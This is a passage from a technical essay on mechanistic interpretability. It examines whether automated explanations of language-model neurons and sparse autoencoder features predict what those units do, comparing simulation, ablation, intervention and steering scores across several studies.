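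This complicates the sceptical argument about explanation scores. A score that rewarded only word matching might still pick out the relevant neurons quite well if the explanations matched words accurately. GPT-4's explanations seem to have been too inaccurate for this. Even in the top-scoring group, about a third of the phrases that fitted an explanation failed to activate its neuron.

Token tracking had an unfair advantage, since Huang and colleagues computed it on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from general text. That could account for part of the gap between the two rankings, but it doesn't explain why the explanations were no better than chance. The tasks also favour token tracking, because each depends on a particular word or number in the prompt. It might do much worse on a task that depended on whether a passage was sarcastic, for example.

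A more serious problem is that a neuron with a correct explanation can fail the interchange test. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every year and 0 on everything else. The explanation "years" is exactly right, but swapping the activation on "2023" for the one on "2000" replaces 5 with 5, so the answer can't change. To pass, the neuron must respond differently to different years, which the explanation "years" doesn't imply.

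Such a neuron might still be useful to the model, perhaps by signalling that the answer should be a year. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons also had an effect, though swapping them didn't. For an explanation that names a whole category, a fairer source prompt would come from outside the category. Huang and colleagues mention "college" as a possible substitute for the year, and their general definition allows such prompts, but in their experiment they drew both prompts in each pair from inside the concept.

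This objection helps show how a good explanation could fail, but it also applies to token tracking. A neuron that responded equally to every year would rank high on token tracking and have no effect when swapped. Since the token-tracking groups did well, many of their neurons must have responded differently to different members of the concept.

### Single neurons, groups and newer models

Huang and colleagues took their results as a sign that individual neurons are the wrong unit for understanding causal effects, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons and one neuron may help represent several. If so, an explanation could describe its neuron correctly and still fail the intervention test, because the other neurons that carry the concept would override the swap.

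Newer work gives single neurons a larger role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb form, and kept the neurons with the largest contributions. With every other neuron set to its average value, they measured

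$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right form with only the chosen neurons active as usual ($C$), with none of them ($\varnothing$), or in the unaltered model ($M$). About 200 neurons were enough to bring this close to 1. Setting those neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference.

They also gave an instruction-tuned version of the same model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions by scaling one neuron to between zero and two times its normal activation. The neuron's automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. An earlier project had chosen that description from 20 candidates by how well a simulator could predict the neuron's activations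 from it, so in this case a simulation score selected a description of a neuron with a clear causal role.

But the description names a word and its context, while the neuron's role is to help produce the name of a capital. Someone could guess that role from the description, but this would be much harder for other neurons, such as one that Arora and colleagues grouped under "say Austin", which has the description 'words ending in "un"'. They also started from neurons with large estimated effects and read the descriptions afterwards. For the Dallas question, they picked 23 of 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations altered the top answer for five of the groups, but not for the one labelled "state". This shows that some well-described neurons have the expected effects, but not how often a good description correctly predicts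 a neuron's effect.

In a second experiment, Yavuz found that a role may not belong to any particular neuron. The questions again had two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". Across three models with between one and two billion parameters, this made the first step's answer the preferred one in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

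Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In eight of the 28 cases, one neuron was enough to change the preferred answer. In 17, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. An explanation that gave one of these neurons a role would be true, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model depended on that neuron alone.

Some of the effect also came from disruption alone. Swapping in activations from a two-step question unrelated to France typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. A swap is therefore more convincing when it produces a specific new answer than when it only makes the old one less likely.

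These results weaken the claim that single neurons can't control a model's behaviour, at least when researchers choose the neurons by their measured or estimated effects. They don't overturn the comparison between explanations and token tracking, because neither Yavuz nor Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by explanation score. That comparison is still based on a 2019 model and on explanations GPT-4 wrote in 2023. A better explainer would probably write more accurate descriptions, which might select relevant neurons about as well as token tracking does.

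The small number of tasks is another limitation. A neuron with the explanation "numerical values" might detect numbers or compare them, and a test on unit conversion could miss the comparison role. Huang and colleagues therefore used two tasks per concept. They regard success on even one task as strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure only lowers confidence in it, because the neuron may matter on a task they didn't test.

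### OpenAI's ablation score

Bills and colleagues had their own intervention test, which they called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{average change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean}} .$$

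The change in output is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, averaged over token positions. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If fixing the neuron at its mean gives a divergence of 0.004 and the simulated activations give 0.001, the ablation score is 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1. A random guess should score 0, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which adapts the method to image classifiers.

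Bills and colleagues had to rescale the simulator's predictions before substituting them for real activations, and they based the rescaling on the correlation between the two. Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the paper's gold standard, but it took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation score, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy. Atkinson and Feucht also say ablation scoring was "proposed but not used", which is true only of the main results. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jeff Wu did the first ablation-scoring experiments and Dan Mossing did the final ones.

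Some algebra shows why the two scores should often agree. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. Let $a_t$ be the real activation on token $t$, $\tilde p_t$ the rescaled prediction, and $k_t$ the sensitivity of the output to the neuron at that token. If we ignore interactions between tokens, the ablation score is about

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t k_t\,(a_t - \tilde p_t)^2}{\sum_t k_t\,(a_t - \bar a)^2} .$$

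If the sensitivity is the same everywhere and the rescaling gives the best straight-line fit, the ablation score equals $r^2$, the square of the simulation score. A simulation score of 0.8 would then correspond to an ablation score of about 0.64. As long as the correlations are positive, both scores would rank explanations in the same order.

They can differ when the neuron affects the output more at some tokens than at others. Suppose the real activation in "We won't stop at the stop sign" is 8 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere. After rescaling, the explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts 4 on each "stop". If the output is equally sensitive to the neuron at every token, the explanation's ablation score is $1 - 32/56 \approx 0.43$. If the neuron affects the output only at the first "stop", the score is $1 - 16/49 \approx 0.67$. If it affects the output only at the second, the score is −15,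 because the explanation's prediction is off by 4 there, while the mean activation is off by only 1.

Ablation scoring can therefore give more weight to mistakes that affect the model's output. But like the simulation score, it can miss an overly broad explanation, and it doesn't test what the neuron does. If the simulator predicts activity on the right full stops at the right strength, replacing the real activations with the predicted ones changes nothing, and the ablation score is 1 whether the neuron capitalises the next word or counts sentences. The intervention tests the predicted activations, and the explanation they come from may not mention any effect.

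Describing a neuron's effect requires evidence about outputs. *ADAG* (2026), a later pipeline from the same team as Arora and colleagues, uses separate prompts for the two kinds of description. For the first, the explainer receives texts that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. For the second, it receives prompts with possible next tokens, each scored from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it, and describes the continuations that the neuron contributes to. For the capitalising neuron, the first description might be "full stops" and the second "words that begin with a capital letter". The sentence counter could have the same first description but would need a different second one. A list of next tokens might not show this neuron's effect if the count only mattered several sentences later.

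## Whether explanations of sparse autoencoder features predict what the features do

Like the capitalising neuron, an SAE feature has an input side and an output side. It is active when the model's state points far enough along the feature's encoder column, and it then adds its decoder row to the reconstruction. The usual explanations and scores use only activations, so they depend on the encoder and not on the decoder.

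Liu and Deng (2026) found in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature's encoder column and decoder row usually point in similar directions in Gemma's SAEs. What activates a feature can still differ from its effect, because later layers may, for example, use a signal that the last word was "primary" to predict the next word.

### Features that fire on one thing and promote another

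*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which connect the two topics. The explanation "competition in business" could predict the feature's activations well without indicating that amplifying it produces text about war.

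Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two sides match. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder row favours most. They get this list from the "logit lens", which applies the model's last step directly to the decoder row and skips the layers in between. The result is a logit for every token, meaning the number that the model converts into a probability. They then compute two scores:

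- The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list.
- The output score measures how much the best-placed token on the list gains when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the output score is the change in

$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p .$$

In one of the Gemma models, a layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose decoder promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

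Among 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

A feature can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. If a feature fired only on "primary" and its decoder favoured "school", its input score would be 0, even though "the word 'primary'" would explain its activations perfectly. The low scores in late layers show only that features there tend to promote different tokens from the ones they fire on. A description of what triggers such a feature is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect.

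### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for features like the one that makes Gemma write about reputation. For one feature, it works as follows:

1. Collect 40 texts on which the feature fires, eight from each fifth of its activation range. Cut each text off at the first token where the feature fires.
2. On ten of these texts, raise the feature's activation at the last token and record which next tokens gain the most probability. From these lists, an explainer writes a short summary of what the feature promotes, such as "numbers".
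3. On the other 30, have the model write up to eight more tokens as usual, and then again with the feature raised.
4. Show a scorer model each passage, followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and read off the probability that it gives to the explanation as the next words.

The score is the average gain in log probability,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{normal text})\big].$$

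A score of 3, for example, means that the intervention typically makes the explanation about 20 times as likely ($e^3 \approx 20$).

A strong enough intervention makes any model write the same thing every time, and that output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of each intervention until the average KL divergence from the model's normal next-token predictions reaches a fixed value.

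In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. They also scored higher than the features of a random SAE. Average scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

Intervention scores in that layer had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores had little correlation in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout, or in layer 41, for reasons that Paulo and colleagues say are unclear. They didn't report how intervention scores correlate with detection scores. The result might be similar, because detection and fuzzing scores have a rank correlation of 0.73.

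The explainer wrote two explanations of each feature. One was based on activating texts and received the fuzzing score, and the other was based on changes in the output and received the intervention score. The negative correlation means that features whose triggers are easier to describe tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects, because those explanations never received an intervention score. To test that, researchers would have to give them one.

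Intervention scoring may also reward word matching. If raising a feature makes the model write "reputation", a scorer will assign a higher probability to an explanation that contains "reputation", partly because language models tend to repeat words already in their context. Paraphrasing the explanations would show how much this affects the scores.

### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test the same description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. Their input test is a form of generation scoring, with five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In their output test, they amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description,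 so guessing would be right a third of the time.

They compared descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence:

- Activating texts are the usual source.
- Vocabulary projection uses the tokens that the logit lens shows the feature promoting or suppressing most.
- Token change uses the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts.

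They also tried giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence at once, and joining the three separate descriptions. The table shows the percentage of features whose description passed the input test, followed by the percentage for the output test. Some of the SAEs encode the model's running state, and others encode the output of its MLP layers, which contain the neurons.

| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B, state | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, state | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
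|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6, 49.2 | 50.4, 35.1 | 30.3, 71.8 | 85.6, 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1, 56.5 | 20.9, 37.2 | 18.2, 64.2 | 71.2, 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7, 54.9 | 22.3, 40.3 | 21.4, 72.0 | 74.0, 43.8 |
| All three, one description | 66.6, 64.9 | 55.7, 48.7 | 36.0, 71.2 | 86.2, 41.8 |
| Three descriptions joined | 57.7, 66.9 | 31.6, 49.9 | 28.5, 75.4 | 84.9, 44.6 |

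The usual descriptions contain some information about effects, but the amount varies greatly. If the judge recognises the right texts for some features and guesses for the rest, the pass rates for activating texts imply that it recognises 58% of Llama's state features, 24% of Gemma's, and 5% of the neurons. But MLP features and neurons do poorly on this test with every kind of description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the model's state only gradually, so their features may be harder to steer with.

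The paper's numbers don't quite support its claim that output-based descriptions score highest on the output test across all models and feature types. For Llama's state features, descriptions based on activating texts scored higher than those based on vocabulary projection and tied with those based on token change. For GPT-2 small's state features, they scored slightly higher than both. The margins of up to 30 points that the paper mentions come from the input test. On the output test, the best output-based description never led by more than nine points.

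Combining the evidence helped on both tests for Gemma. For Llama's neurons, none of the combinations beat vocabulary projection on the output test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested published descriptions of the Llama neurons that an earlier project had picked from several candidates by simulation score. These passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary descriptions based on activating texts. They passed the output test 39.0% of the time, compared with 36.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing descriptions by simulation score improved predictions of when a neuron fires but did little, if anything, to improve predictions of its effect.

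Both tests have familiar weaknesses. The prompt for the input test calls for sentences that include the description's own words and neutral sentences that are completely unrelated to it, so an overly broad description can easily pass. In the output test, the judge looks for the description's literal words as well as its themes, and the other two sets of texts come from random features. A vague description such as "conflict" would probably be enough for the judge to pick out the feature that promotes "trade war".

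Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions for each of 100 Gemma features, one from activating texts and one from vocabulary projection. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as competition and war, and for another 23%, the description from vocabulary projection was more general. For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests, so the two kinds of description probably agree less often among features in general.

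Output-based descriptions can also help find a feature's trigger. Some features appear "dead" because they don't fire on anything in the dataset researchers search for activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what 1,850 such features promoted, and activated 62% of those that encode the model's state and 9% of those in MLP layers. For 73% of the revived features, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. These features seem to respond to words similar to the ones they promote, but an explainer that relied on the dataset would have had no examples of them firing.

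### Reading associations from the weights

Liu and Deng compare a feature's encoder column with the model's token embeddings, which suggests which tokens the feature recognises. They also compare its decoder row with the vectors the model uses to compute logits, which suggests which tokens the feature promotes. Neither comparison uses prompts or an explainer.

They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-ranked tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest. For example, one qualifying Gemma feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of Gemma's features meet this standard when judged by their decoder rows, and the encoder columns gave similar results.

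The exact share depends on the three thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median for one chosen layer. Half of that layer's features would therefore pass any single test, regardless of what the features do. A feature that promotes synonyms with few letters in common also scores lower on the spelling test. So the result doesn't show that three quarters of the features have no describable effect.

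In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers activate on a clear group of tokens, while over half of the features in the last layer promote a clear group of tokens in the output. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features pass the test for either.

To test the decoder readings, Liu and Deng set a semantic feature's activation to zero on the text that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they removed another feature that was active at the same position but had no clear group of tokens. Across 16 sets of up to 100 pairs, in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, removing the semantic feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

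Much of this follows from how they chose the features. Let $z_i$ be the feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder row and $u_t$ the vector that gives token $t$ its logit. Removing the feature subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the model's state. If later layers simply passed this on, and we ignore normalisation, the logit would change by

$$\Delta_t \approx -z_i\,(d_i\cdot u_t).$$

Liu and Deng had selected features for which $d_i\cdot u_t$ is unusually large for a few tokens. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the later layers, which the logit lens ignores, don't cancel the effect. The comparison may also favour the semantic features, because they were at their strongest on these texts, while the controls only had to be active.

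A feature can also influence the model without promoting any word, by changing attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find features that make a token attend to a few particular others, and features that make a token attract attention from later ones. Removing the first kind changed attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched control, and removing the second kind by a median of at least nine times as much.

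They found such features at every depth, including the middle layers of Llama, where hardly any feature has a clear word on either side. An explanation might still describe the texts on which one of these features fires, and it might score well. But it would probably name a topic or a type of word and leave out what the feature does, which is to direct later tokens to a position in the text.

### Do higher scores mean better steering?

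Steering means changing a feature's activation to push the model's output towards a concept. People usually choose which feature to steer by its label, so they rely on the label to predict the effect.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score from SAEBench with a steering score. To get the steering score, they amplified 100 features, and a judge rated the output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the feature's description ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The score is

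$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. Since the judge looks for the feature's automated description, this partly tests whether the description predicts the effect. A low score can also mean that the feature has little effect or makes the text incoherent.

Across the 90 SAEs, the two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, which means they ranked about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order and about 35% in opposite orders. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with around 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

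Wang and colleagues then selected features that strongly changed how confident the model was about the next token. This improved steering, but the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. That goes too far, because they recalculated only the steering score for the selected features, while the interpretability score still described the whole SAE.

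Even the original correlation compares SAEs, not individual features. It is relevant to choosing between SAEs, but it doesn't show whether the feature with the best-scoring label in an SAE will steer better than its neighbours.

Arad and colleagues report more success with their output score. On a benchmark with 500 concepts, removing features with low output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times) in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times) in layer 31. Their headline improvement of two to three times is relative to other researchers' published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The smaller gains over their own unfiltered features are still good evidence that choosing features by their effects works better than choosing them by labels alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that selecting features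 only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid combining everything into one number. They rate a description on four measures:

- Clarity is high if texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than texts that don't.
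- Purity is high if the strongest activations occur only on the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

If $R_0$ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, faithfulness is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

For example, an increase from 10% to 40% gives 0.33. Taking the highest of several settings favours the description slightly, because even a feature with no effect will sometimes exceed $R_0$ by chance.

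For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation-based scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This suggests that a high simulation score is limited evidence that a description captures even what activates a neuron. Puri and colleagues don't give a comparable result for faithfulness.

### What a failed steering test means

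Nobody designed simulation, detection or fuzzing scores to measure a feature's effects. That is a fair defense of all three, but it doesn't help someone who reads the label "war" on a feature and expects to steer with it. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the explanations of 50 features from a Gemma 2 SAE by hand and judged that 38% failed. Some of the failed explanations described the input when the feature was about predicting the output.

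But steering is an imperfect test of a label. It often pushes a feature far beyond its normal range, where the output can become repetitive. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubled their usual limits, one feature for buying things made the model write "purchase" again and again. This shows which word the feature can force, but not what it contributes at normal strength. Open-ended prompts such as "I think" can also be misleading, because a feature that promotes "war" after "trade" may do something different without that context. Paulo and colleagues reduce this problem by intervening on texts where the feature is already active.

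Removing a feature from such a text is closer to testing its normal role. Khera did this in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, using GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Of 89 candidate features, six passed a strict statistical test of whether the model needed them, and five of those six had published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging for the interpretations, but the abstract doesn't give the number of fitting interpretations among the other 83 features, so we can't tell whether features with fitting interpretations were more likely to pass.

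Steering tests can also reject a correct label. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school", a sensible continuation of "primary". The label "the word 'primary'" therefore predicts the effect quite well if we ask what the model would write after that word. But a judge looking for "primary" in the output would count most of the text as a failure.

The same thing could happen with a feature that fires on every "bank", including river banks. If amplifying it in a steering test makes the model write about accounts and loans, a judge would probably accept the description "financial institutions" and reject "the word 'bank'", although only the second correctly describes when the feature fires. Detection tests with random negatives have a similar weakness, since they can fail to tell the two descriptions apart.

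In a better test, a language model would use the description and a particular prompt to predict how the output will change when someone raises or removes the feature. Researchers could then compare that prediction with what happens, and repeat the test with shuffled descriptions. A description of what triggers a feature could then score well even if its own words don't appear in the output. For example, "the word 'primary'" would get credit for helping the model predict "school".
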